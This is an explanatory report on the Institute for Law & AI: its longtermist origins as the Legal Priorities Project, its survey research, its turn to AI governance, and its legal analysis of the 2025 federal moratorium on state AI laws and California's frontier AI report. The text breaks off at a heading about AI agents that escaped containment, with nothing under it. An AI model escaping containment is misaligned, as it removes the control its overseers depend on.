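# The Institute for Law & AI: its theory of change and how its strategy has shifted

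## What is the Institute for Law & AI, and how did it begin?

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that studies the legal problems artificial intelligence raises and advises the people who write and apply the rules. Its director is Christoph Winter, an assistant professor of law and AI at the University of Cambridge, and it has hubs in Washington, DC, and Cambridge. According to *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, a description of the institute on its own website, LawAI has no party affiliation, has three teams working on US policy, EU law and longer-range research, and offers fellowships for lawyers and scholars. It began as the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a small research group that studied the much wider subject of how law could protect people who are not yet born.

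Several ideas from outside the law shaped that group. One is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters argue that far more people may live in the future than live today, and that people now can foreseeably affect those lives. Another is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A third is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

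In the charitable world, a theory of change is an organisation's account of how it expects its activities to produce the outcomes it wants. A legal research group needs one more than most organisations do, because many steps separate a law review article from a safer world. Field-building, another term from the charitable world, means recruiting, training and connecting people so that more of them work on a subject.

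### The founding

The idea for the project came from the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the autumn of 2018. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. In its launch post, the Legal Priorities Project named four founders: Winter, who led the project and taught at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, at the time; Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI; Eric Martínez of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt, who now goes by Jonas Freund.

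Accounts of the starting date differ because they count from different events. The group at Harvard had the idea in 2018. In its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project said it began in late 2019, and LawAI also gives 2019 as the year Winter and Martínez launched the project with help from the other two. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry, *Legal Priorities Project*, gives 2020, when the project went public. That summer it ran its first research fellowship, with six places for 72 applicants, and on 30 August it announced itself to the effective altruism community.

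By then the founders had registered a nonprofit and held a seminar at Harvard Law School. They had also raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who gave on the advice of the donor adviser Effective Giving. They wanted to establish "legal priorities research" as a new academic field, and they were considering a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years.

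### The 2021 research agenda

*Legal Priorities Research* (Winter, Schuett and colleagues, January 2021) set out the programme for that field and divided the work into two levels. In meta-level research, scholars work out which problems lawyers should study to help with the world's most pressing problems, for example by comparing the leverage of international and national law over AI. In object-level research, they study those problems, for example by examining whether German criminal law already punishes people for raising the risk of a catastrophic AI accident.

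The agenda's introduction, reprinted in the National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for an American webinar, explains why to start with the choice of problem. It argues that new technologies could end the human future or ruin it, and that the people with most to lose have no representation in today's political and economic systems. These dangers, and the opportunities to reduce them, vary greatly in size, so the choice of project is one of the main things that determine how much good a piece of legal research does. It concludes that scholars should choose topics by expected impact, meaning the value of what the research might achieve, weighted by the chance that it achieves it.

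The Legal Priorities Project summarized the test in a reply to a reader of the launch post. It looked for areas where much is at stake, few people already work, and progress is possible. It hesitated over nuclear security because it might be less neglected than the other areas.

Winter said in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), that one can accept this method and reject longtermism. Scholars may rank problems by other values, provided they are explicit about their assumptions. Winter also stressed that the aim was to use law to address the biggest problems in the world, which need not be the biggest problems within law.

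Winter, Schuett and colleagues chose four focus areas: artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design, and meta-research on how legal scholars should prioritise. They left space governance and animal law for later. Extreme climate change had been on the list at launch five months earlier but was in neither group, though a summer fellow later wrote a chapter on it.

They gave two reasons for focusing on AI. Researchers who compare global problems broadly agreed that shaping AI's development was among the most pressing, and very few legal scholars had written about its long-term effects. As a rough measure of the danger, they cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, but advised readers not to rely on the exact number. Lawyers could check the second reason for themselves. The first is weaker than it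 sounds, because all three works cited for the agreement came from organisations within or close to effective altruism. The founders had largely adopted their movement's ranking of global problems and asked what law could do about AI.

They thought that what law could do depended on the kind of risk. Accidents raised questions about safety regulation, liability and whether European rules would spread abroad. For deliberate misuse, the questions ranged from limits on publishing dangerous research to constitutional limits on surveillance. They also worried that courts relying on AI judges could fix today's values in place and make the law resistant to change.

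John Bliss, a legal scholar who was a fellow at the project, studied lawyers working in this way. In *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024) called their approach the "priorities methodology", in which advocates use formal procedures to select goals and strategies, and try to keep cognitive biases out of the choice. He considered it an innovation in the tradition of lawyering for social change, but saw tension when its users try to mobilise a broader movement. A group that selects its causes by a strict procedure has less room for what new recruits care about.

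### From scholarship to protection

The agenda and the early programmes imply a sequence of steps. Scholars take up the agenda's questions, and their work makes the protection of future generations a respectable legal subject. Lawmakers, judges and litigators then draw on that work to create duties or enforce existing ones, and those duties change what governments and companies do. The National Academies' decision to put the agenda in front of a biosecurity audience is a small sign that people outside the movement read it, but this is evidence only about the start of the sequence.

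The last link, from written law to actual protection, is probably the weakest. Constitutions mentioned future generations long before the project existed, and according to Winter, 81 of those in force in 2021 did so. Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, a working paper for the project, compared the strength of such clauses on paper with their effects in practice, which were often poor. Winter cited the paper's example of Nigeria and South Sudan, whose constitutions provided for funds for future generations that were never created. Constitutions also last only about 16 years on average, a short time for protecting future generations.

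Winter thought that Germany and Brazil had done better because protection there grew out of environmental rights. Winter's best guess was that advocates should tie the rights of future people to those of people now alive. Winter also doubted that legislators were the right audience, because future people cannot vote and courts in liberal democracies are used to protecting groups that lose elections.

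A pseudonymous reader of the German legal forum Verfassungsblog took the opposite view, arguing that if legislators cannot say what would violate a duty of "securing the future", they can write little more than mission statements. The reader gave the environmental clause in Germany's constitution as an example. Winter and the reader disagree about whether courts will give a vague duty enough content to bind anybody. Winter conceded that precise rules may work better in the near term, but said that broad ones can grow as moral attitudes change.

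### The survey of legal academics

Much of the project's early research was meant to make the subject respectable, which was the second step in the chain. The best example is *Protecting Future Generations*, a survey by Martínez and Winter. If law professors already believed that the law should protect people in the far future, a younger scholar could take up the subject without seeming eccentric.

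Martínez and Winter surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world. Harris reports in a summary of the paper that 88.6% were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal. For the central questions, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of different groups, and how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people living at various times in the future, foreigners, animals, the environment and artificial intelligence.

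In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Martínez and Winter reported that respondents wanted the law to protect people living more than 100 years from now about two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did. That would give these future people roughly the protection respondents thought living people already had. The gap was wider than for any other group.

The survey also covered standing, the right to bring a case before a court. Just over half of respondents (51%) saw a reasonable legal basis for granting it to people living more than a century from now, according to a review of the paper on the Environmental Law Institute's website. The figure was 68% for people living within the next century and 74% for the environment.

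A further set of questions concerned whether law can influence the distant future at all, through mechanisms that are both predictable and feasible. These are the shares who agreed at least somewhat:

| Area of law | More than 100 years ahead | More than 1,000 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Law in general | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Environmental | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional | 82% | 43% |
| Property | 78% | 44% |
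| International | 77% | 47% |
| Tort | 73% | 33% |
| Administrative | 72% | 37% |
| Contract | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal | 63% | 32% |

The top two rows are inconsistent. Environmental law is part of the law, so anyone who thinks it can shape the next century should think the same of law in general. Winter called this one of the funniest results and suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific claim more likely than the general claim that includes it. Harris thinks experts underrate the law when the question is abstract. Under either explanation, the wording affected the answers, so the percentages are less reliable than they appear.

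Of the seven problems they were asked about, respondents were also least hopeful about artificial intelligence, the one the project most wanted to work on. Some 56% saw workable legal mechanisms for it, compared with 84% for climate change.

Martínez and Winter concluded that legal longtermism is common sense, and even "a democratic mandate". Their second survey, of more than 1,000 American adults, pointed the same way. But the conclusion holds only for a mild version of longtermism. Respondents used a 0-to-100 scale, so they could ask for more protection for everyone without giving anything up, and the academics did want more for living people, animals and foreigners too. They still ranked living people above future ones. Longtermism is a claim about priorities, and respondents didn't have to choose between groups in the paired questions. The sample leaned heavily liberal, though Martínez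 and Winter found the same main pattern among conservatives. Harris notes that respondents living in Asia answered some questions differently.

### Fellowships, a prize and a conference

The project also recruited directly. Its summer research fellowship grew from six places in 2020 to fifteen in 2021, when 148 people applied. In 2022 it added the Legal Priorities Summer Institute, a week in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. The summer institute had 473 applicants for 35 places, and 402 of the applicants (85%) had little or no previous exposure to longtermism.

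Those newcomers were the intended audience, but the Legal Priorities Project reported that only 14 of the 35 participants were new or nearly new to the ideas. About 3% of the newcomers who applied took part, compared with 30% of the applicants who already knew the subject. Applicants with prior interest may have submitted stronger applications. Even so, the institute brought in fewer new people than the 85% figure suggests.

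A writing competition the same year offered prizes of $2,500 to $30,000 for papers on how cost-benefit analysis, the method US agencies use to weigh regulations, could account for existential and catastrophic risks. The judges included a Harvard law professor and a retired senior economist from the White House office that reviews regulations. Six papers won prizes. The project later listed the competition among its possible mistakes, because poor timing and coordination might reduce its impact.

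In June 2022 the project and Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg, a former summer fellow, held what they described as the first conference on longtermism and the law. Sixty-seven researchers applied and about 30 took part. Martínez and Winter's article on common sense appeared in the online symposium that followed. The organisers later thought the conference might have covered too many subjects.

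Participants rated these events highly. On a ten-point scale of how likely they were to recommend them to a colleague, they gave the Summer Institute 9.1 and the Hamburg forum 8.9. The Legal Priorities Project collected these scores right after the events, when participants knew whether they had enjoyed them but could hardly judge the effect on their careers. It followed up with institute participants after four months and forum participants after eight, and published a selection of their replies. One participant had turned down a corporate law firm to look for policy work, and another had started a working group on law and AI.

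These replies cannot show what participants would have done otherwise. Anyone who applies for a week on the long-term future is probably already thinking about a change of direction. The 438 applicants who did not get a place, especially those who narrowly missed one, would have made a useful comparison, but the project said it lacked the staff to follow up closely with participants or other applicants. Career moves are better evidence because outsiders can check them. Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos, both fellows in 2021, became full-time researchers at the project, and other alumni went to the Centre for the Governance of AI and Rethink Priorities, two research organisations with roots in effective altruism. Those hires count as success for a group trying to create a field, though they also show the field growing mostly inside the community that founded it.

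## Why did it turn to AI, and what changed in its plan?

In its 2022 annual report, published in May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project said that AI would become more central to its research. AI had been one of its four focus areas since 2021, so the change was mostly that the project planned to give up other work. Its research staff, equivalent to 3.6 full-time people in 2022, had divided their time among the rights of future generations, climate change, biological risks, AI, and what ordinary people understand by "existential risk".

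### Five reasons

Three of the five developments the project listed concerned AI. Transformative AI now looked much closer, which the project had not expected two and a half years earlier. The project cited recent breakthroughs and several lines of evidence but gave no date or probability of its own.

ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 had also made legal scholars and policymakers more willing to take AI seriously. The project thought officials might come to worry about misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, which would make useful laws possible. But it thought they could also see only AI's power and adopt harmful policies that later governments would struggle to undo. Lawyers would have work in either case, whether helping a willing legislature or heading off a bad bill.

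The third development was growing agreement among researchers about which measures would help. The project's examples were safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and compute governance, which works by controlling the specialised chips that AI developers need. This may be the most practical of the three reasons for a group of lawyers, because specific measures raise legal questions they can answer, such as whether an agency has the power to demand a safety test.

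Another reason, according to the Legal Priorities Project, was that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work since the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading patron of effective altruism. Finally, the project believed it had largely made its case that legal protection for future generations is common sense, and expected more research on the point to produce fewer insights and do less for its reputation.

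These two reasons are in tension. If returns were falling because the project had already persuaded its audience, that audience should have been friendly, not wary. Both reasons could be true of different people, such as professors who answered a survey before the collapse and officials who heard about longtermism after it. The project published no measure of either effect.

Funding may also have encouraged the turn to AI, though this is an inference, since the project did not list funding among its five reasons. The EA Forum entry *Institute for Law and AI* recorded the project's grants as of July 2022: nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund (FTX's charitable fund), more than $260,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $130,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The Future Fund supplied about three quarters of that money, and slightly more than the project spent in all of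 2022. Fundraising had gone very well until then. Of 14 grant applications since 2019, funders had approved ten in full and three in part, and one was pending. The project then wrote that some of the large effective altruist grantmakers it relied on had scaled down. It wanted a wider set of donors, and people outside the movement are probably easier to interest in AI than in the distant future.

Difficulty recruiting may also have contributed to the turn to AI. The project had advertised four senior research posts in 2022, received 79 applications and hired one person, Matthijs Maas. It blamed a shortage of senior legal researchers who were already familiar with longtermism or existential risk.

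Reputation and money can explain why the project moved away from longtermism, but not why it chose AI. They would have justified a turn to biosecurity about as well, and the project had already started work there. Laurens Prins, its head of legal strategies, had interviewed and surveyed experts to find the most promising legal measures against biological risks. The case for choosing AI over biosecurity depends on the three developments in AI.

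### What the project would do more of, and less of

The Legal Priorities Project narrowed its focus in stages. It would prioritize existential risk over other ways of improving the long-run future, AI over other existential risks, and specific near-term measures over theoretical work on AI governance.

The project would also pay more attention to American law. If transformative AI arrived soon, a company based in the United States would be more likely to build it, so American rules would matter most. The project wanted to study the First Amendment, which protects free speech and might protect some of what AI developers publish, and Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. It also wanted to study the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political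 importance. It would continue its work on international law and other jurisdictions.

The project also planned more reports and primers for decision-makers, because law reviews are slow. Maas produced much of the early output. In November 2023, *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) presented 283 pages on the field's metaphors, definitions and proposals. One report surveyed 55 analogies for AI and their implications for policy, and another collected 101 definitions of 69 terms. Each of the three opened with an executive summary and overview tables. They came out faster than journal articles usually do, but they seem more useful to researchers entering the field than to officials amending a bill.

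The project planned no new major research on general legal protection for future generations. It also planned to somewhat reduce what it called "field-building inspired research", studies meant partly to establish legal longtermism as a subject, such as its surveys of law professors. The project gave an encyclopedia entry on legal longtermism as an example of work to reduce, but it also listed talks about publishing such entries among its current activities.

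### Two limits on the change

The Legal Priorities Project added that it was not moving away from field-building activities such as fellowships. It hoped to run both the Summer Institute and the Summer Research Fellowship in 2023, or at least one of them. It would take fewer fellows, between five and ten, and they would mostly work on questions set by staff and partner organisations.

The fellowship did go ahead, but with a new subject. The Legal Priorities Project's call for applications, *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023*, offered $10,000 for 8 to 12 weeks of research on existential risks from AI. The Project would consider other existential risks only in exceptional cases. Suggested topics included strict liability for dangerous AI development, the powers of US agencies and the design of an international body for AI. The annual report had said the fellowship was for people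 already familiar with longtermism, but the call required only a willingness to engage with existential risks from AI.

The call attracted 864 applications, 122 of them from the United States, a small share for a programme with so many American topics. Timing may explain part of this. A commenter pointed out that students at good law schools settle their summer plans well before late June. The project agreed, and explained that its funder would pay only if it found suitable applicants. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $75,000 for the fellowship, enough for seven stipends.

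The Legal Priorities Project also limited its policy work, because it thought it was better placed to give policymakers useful research than to persuade them. It would work only with existing policy efforts, and would engage directly only where the possible benefits were high and the dangers low. The dangers it had in mind were polarising the debate, drawing attention to hazardous information, and fixing mediocre policies in place. It also wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse. When many groups can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if all the others judge it harmful. Consulting the others first reduces that danger.

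The project was already doing some policy work before it turned to AI. In 2022 it did research for a British bill on the wellbeing of future generations, a United Nations declaration on the same subject, and the Maastricht Principles, a statement of the human rights of future generations. It learned from talks with policymakers that year how much small details matter, including the temperament of the decision-maker.

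LawAI has kept the fellowships but loosened its restraint on policy. In 2023 the project was still discussing whether to offer consulting research, mainly to organisations concerned with advanced AI. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists consulting for governments, academia and industry as one of three core activities, alongside research and field-building. Giving advice that a legislature requests is compatible with the 2023 limit, but proposing new laws is harder to reconcile with it.

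### A theory of change in six steps

The Legal Priorities Project presented its revised theory of change in a six-step diagram, which it called oversimplified. It explained only some of the steps in prose. Step 1 supplies a risk scenario, a specific account of how a catastrophe might happen. The project thought it had an advantage in Step 4 and, to a lesser extent, in Steps 5 and 6. It wanted to work closely with other organisations on the other steps, and hoped its training programmes would bring more people into Steps 4 to 6.

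Step 4 turns a risk scenario into legal questions, and it has three parts:

1. Identify what the key actors, such as governments or AI companies, could do or refrain from doing.
2. Judge which of these actions they should take or avoid.
3. Establish which of them the law permits or requires.

Maas and Winter were planning a paper at the time that shows how the parts connect. It was about large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. They planned to ask whether rules on the uses of AI can deal with dangers that arise earlier, during research and training. If not, better safety evaluations might fill the gap. They would then examine whether existing legal principles, such as the precautionary principle, already require developers to carry out these evaluations, and what harm such a broad duty might do. If the duty already exists, a regulator or a court can act without a new statute.

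The original plan began with scholarship. Under this one, the institute would begin with a danger and look for somebody with the power to reduce it, so its work would start much closer to a decision. The weakness is that later steps depend on earlier ones. If the risk scenario is wrong, the legal analysis will matter little, even if it is sound.

### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

The project proposed a shortcut for cost-benefit analysis to judge which actions are desirable. The Most Important Case Hypothesis holds that most of a law's net effect on society may come from how well it handles a few extremely important cases, however suitable it is on average. A "case" is any situation the law affects, whether or not anyone goes to court. For existential risk, the project expected the law's effect on the probability of the chosen scenario to be decisive.

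A law's value is its ordinary net benefit plus the reduction in the probability of catastrophe times the size of the loss. In the following example, which uses invented figures, two bills would regulate AI developers, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion.

| Bill | Ordinary net benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Value of that change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$2 billion | Falls by 1 in 100,000 | +$1 billion | +$3 billion |
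| B, as forecast | −$3 billion | Falls by 100 in 100,000 | +$100 billion | +$97 billion |
| B, if the forecast is too hopeful | −$3 billion | Falls by 5 in 100,000 | +$5 billion | +$2 billion |
| B, if it backfires | −$3 billion | Rises by 5 in 100,000 | −$5 billion | −$8 billion |

On the original forecast, Bill B is far better overall, although Bill A is better on ordinary costs and benefits. But A is better overall if B lowers the risk by less than 6 in 100,000, and nobody can reliably forecast a law's effect on such a rare event that precisely. B could even raise the risk, for instance if companies moved their most dangerous work to a country with weaker rules. Assuming a larger loss makes the ordinary benefits matter less, but it also magnifies the effect of any error in the forecast.

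The shortcut can mislead in other ways. A law may reduce one catastrophic risk but increase another, and an analyst who considers only one scenario will miss this. For example, a government might take control of AI development to prevent accidents and thereby make tyranny easier. A law's ordinary costs can also matter in the catastrophic scenario, because a legislature may repeal an expensive law before the danger arrives.

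The answer also depends on how much weight the future gets. The Legal Priorities Project based the hypothesis on longtermist cost-benefit analysis, without the discount rates that governments usually apply to future benefits. At an annual discount rate of 3%, a loss 200 years from now counts for less than 1/300 as much as the same loss today.

The project called its definition tentative and said the hypothesis might fail entirely. It wanted to work with forecasters on the probabilities, and to study how judges and policymakers would interpret important terms before anyone put them into a statute. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski were preparing a more direct test, in which real judges would decide the same cases of catastrophic risk under different laws. This could show whether a law's wording changes a judgment, but not whether the judgment would prevent a disaster. The project still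 expected to spend most of its research time on more traditional legal analysis.

### A new name and a shorter explanation

The organisation changed its name after it changed its strategy. In a post dated 28 November 2023, Maas still called the reports part of LPP's series. On 7 February 2024 the organisation advertised a fellowship as LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". The new name probably became public between those dates, but the exact day is uncertain because the organisation's EA Forum entry lists no post announcing it. The suggested citation in *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), one of the November reports, now uses the new name, but the institute may have updated it later.

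LawAI's vocabulary changed at about the same time. The 2023 fellowship call repeatedly mentioned existential risk. In the 2024 announcement, LawAI wrote about risks from transformative AI and did not use the word "existential", although many of the suggested topics were the same.

The project had also promised a separate theory of change for AI risk by the middle of 2023. It seems never to have published one, and none appears among the posts in the EA Forum entry. The nearest public document is *Advanced AI governance*, in which Maas maps the field's problems, its main actors, their means of influence and the policies researchers have proposed. It surveys other people's strategies, and Maas says that including a work does not mean endorsing it. A fuller plan may have circulated privately, since the project offered major donors and close collaborators a confidential version of its annual report.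 The project listed among its mistakes that discussions of its theory of change had lasted several months, and that staff sometimes could not connect their own goals to the organisation's.

LawAI says on its current website that, after exploring subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, it became convinced that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge of our time and saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research. A short page for a general audience has to leave things out, but this one also changes the emphasis. The research gap had been an argument for working on AI since 2021, and by 2023 the project was reporting that legal scholars had begun to take the subject more seriously. By then, expected AI timelines had shortened, and the attention AI received and the reputation of the project's founding ideas had also changed. LawAI does not discuss these changes on the page,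 and it mentions neither longtermism nor FTX.

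## How does its legal analysis reach lawmakers in the United States and the European Union?

The institute planned in 2023 to work closer to decision-makers, and it has since hired the staff to do so. In 2022, the Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff and spent $1.1 million. LawAI ended 2025 with 28 staff, up from 20 a year earlier, and spent $5.1 million that year, about 71% of it on staff. It expected to grow by another 50% in 2026.

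### Three teams and a consulting service

The US Law and Policy team, led by Mackenzie Arnold, studies the powers that agencies have or need, the regulation of computing power, and liability and insurance. Computing power is a convenient target for regulators because only a few companies make the specialised chips, and officials can count chips more easily than track data or algorithms. The EU Law team focuses on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. Legal Frontiers, led by co-founder Cullen O'Keefe, develops proposals for problems that lawmakers have barely begun to address.

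LawAI advises American state and federal legislatures by drafting model laws, reviewing proposals and briefing staff on specific legal questions. Outsiders can seldom see what this private advice changes. The fight over state AI laws in 2025 is easier to study because LawAI published most of its analysis while the Senate was still rewriting the text.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress usually replaces the state rules it preempts with national ones, but the House bill included almost no replacements.

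Supporters had reason to use a budget bill because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. A minority of senators can block an ordinary bill unless 60 of the 100 vote to move it forward. But each provision in a reconciliation bill must satisfy the Byrd Rule, which requires it to change federal spending or revenue in a way that isn't "merely incidental" to another purpose. A provision without such an effect can still qualify if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has it. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply.

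Gabriel Weil, a law professor and LawAI fellow, argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025) that the House version failed on both counts. The House had attached the ban to $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its own computer systems, which the department can do whether or not states regulate AI. Weil also cited a precedent from 2021, when the parliamentarian advised against including a higher minimum wage in a budget bill even though it would have substantially affected the budget.

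Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, then made the ban a condition of a grant. States would have to stop enforcing AI laws to receive a share of $500 million in new money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared this version on 21 June, which Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called a surprise move. Cruz had changed the feature Weil objected to, so the decision did not refute Weil, but it does show how quickly drafters can revise a bill so that a legal objection no longer applies.

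LawAI responded within days. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that far more than $500 million was at stake. One subsection applied the condition only to new money, but the subsection on when the Commerce Department could take back grants had no such limit. A state that accepted any of the new money and later broke the terms, even by accident, could lose its share of the $42.45 billion the government had already committed. Even a state that refused the new money might have to comply with the ban to recover an old grant that the department had withdrawn for another reason, such as poor performance.

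Charlie Bullock and Arnold also thought AI companies could probably sue to enforce the ban, because the text stated a flat prohibition and did not make loss of the grant the only penalty. Courts had allowed private lawsuits under similar wording in an airline deregulation law. If courts did so again, a state could face lawsuits even if the Commerce Department chose not to act.

MacDonough met Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, on the evening of 25 June. Cantwell said afterwards that the parliamentarian wanted the ban rewritten (The Hill, *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*). A source told the news site Axios that the problem was which pool of funding it affected (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025).

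The next day, Arnold and Bullock (2025) set out both objections in a private memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, which LawAI later published. They argued that a company's right to sue can't be a condition of a grant, because the company neither gives nor receives the money. They also explained how to amend the moratorium to fix each problem, which could have helped its supporters as much as its opponents.

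Under Cruz's revised text, only states that took new money could still lose their older grants, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a journalist's account of the dispute.

The last change came on 29 June. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on performers' voices, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to list such laws as exempt. That evening Arnold and Bullock (2025), in another commentary titled *The AI Moratorium*, warned that the exemptions would probably fail. The new text protected a listed law only if that law placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the burden of the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies. Partly because of a comma, they read the condition as applying to every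 item on the list and not only to the last.

Blackburn gave up the compromise the following night and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### How much credit LawAI deserves

LawAI says it became the "go-to advisor" on the moratorium in June, briefed congressional staff, and wrote memos that circulated widely. It does not claim to have defeated the provision.

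Others used LawAI's work. On 26 June, two researchers at the conservative Heritage Foundation, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), quoted its analysis of the broadband money in *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*. They used the legal point to make a political argument that the ban would bind the wrong states, because California could easily afford to give up its $1.9 billion but small conservative states could not. The day before the vote, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation referred readers to LawAI for more on the exemptions (MacKenzie, *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*). Obsolete reproduced LawAI's summary of the final changes.

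LawAI's effect on the outcome is harder to establish. Its commentary on broadband money appeared between 21 and 26 June, so the senators or the parliamentarian may have read it before they met on the 25th. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also analysed these clauses, and a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website contains a similar warning about clawbacks. LawAI's argument about private lawsuits might be a better test of its influence, since the reported dispute was about money. Arnold and Bullock still considered the problem of private lawsuits unsolved on 30 June.

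Blackburn later said there were "problems with the language" of the compromise, which fits both LawAI's analysis and that of EPIC (2025), a privacy group that made the same point about the exemptions on 30 June. Blackburn also had political reasons to change course. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) describes pressure from left-leaning advocacy groups and from figures on the right such as Steve Bannon. Opponents also included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

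Perrigo and Chow do not mention LawAI in their account of the vote, and neither does *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). The lopsided vote also makes the question look more settled than it was, because even Cruz voted for removal once the provision had lost. LawAI probably helped by making the compromise harder to defend to people who already had reasons to dislike it, but the Senate might well have reached the same result without that help.

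### California's report on frontier AI

LawAI had more time to comment on California's policy for frontier AI, the most capable models. A group of experts published a draft report in March 2025 at Governor Gavin Newsom's request. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three sets of comments that LawAI's staff sent on 8 April.

One set of recommendations, by Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, dealt with which models a law should cover. Legislators often use a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, but technical progress makes any fixed number obsolete. Arnold and Bernardo wanted a capable agency to review the threshold regularly, within limits set by the legislature. They also suggested testing models' abilities as a second way to decide which ones are covered. On liability, Weil and Arnold advised against shielding developers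 from lawsuits while the size of the risks and the best precautions remain uncertain.

The clearest correction concerns whistleblowers. The draft could be read as protecting employees who report a danger only if their company has broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that such a rule would reward companies for weak policies. They offered replacement wording based on federal law, which protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. They also proposed a government hotline for such reports.

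*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in its final version on 17 June. LawAI says it was satisfied with that version but doesn't say which of its suggestions were accepted. Its satisfaction is weak evidence that it influenced the report, because others also gave feedback and LawAI had already agreed with much of the draft.

The California Legislature mentions the final report among its reasons for *SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers. This suggests that LawAI's comments may have influenced the law through the report, but not its whistleblower protections. The bill's sponsors already had that idea, since Bullock and Arnold had cited the bill in April as an example of the protection they wanted.

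### The executive order on state laws

The Trump administration returned to preemption in November 2025, when a draft executive order leaked. Bullock analysed the draft on 20 November, doubted that the planned AI Litigation Task Force would have good legal grounds for challenging state laws, and raised concerns about the plan to withhold federal grants from states. President Trump signed the order on 11 December, and Bullock (2025) found it virtually identical in substance to the draft.

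Six months later, the administration had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). States had introduced more AI bills than the year before. This fits Bullock's doubts but does not confirm them, because the administration may have held back for political reasons and no judge had ruled on its arguments.

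The order could also work as a threat. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that some Missouri lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill in April 2026 because they feared losing $900 million in broadband funds. Bullock had discussed this kind of chilling effect with journalists before Trump signed the order. Even if a legal analysis convinces legislators that the government would probably lose in court, they may not want to risk money their state depends on.

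Bullock proposed that Congress preempt narrow categories of state law and pass substantive federal rules in return. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 took a similar approach. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years and impose safety duties on the largest developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Others had long suggested combining preemption with a federal standard, so the resemblance is weak evidence of LawAI's influence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had recommended LawAI's analysis a year earlier, opposed the draft.

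### AI agents that escaped containment

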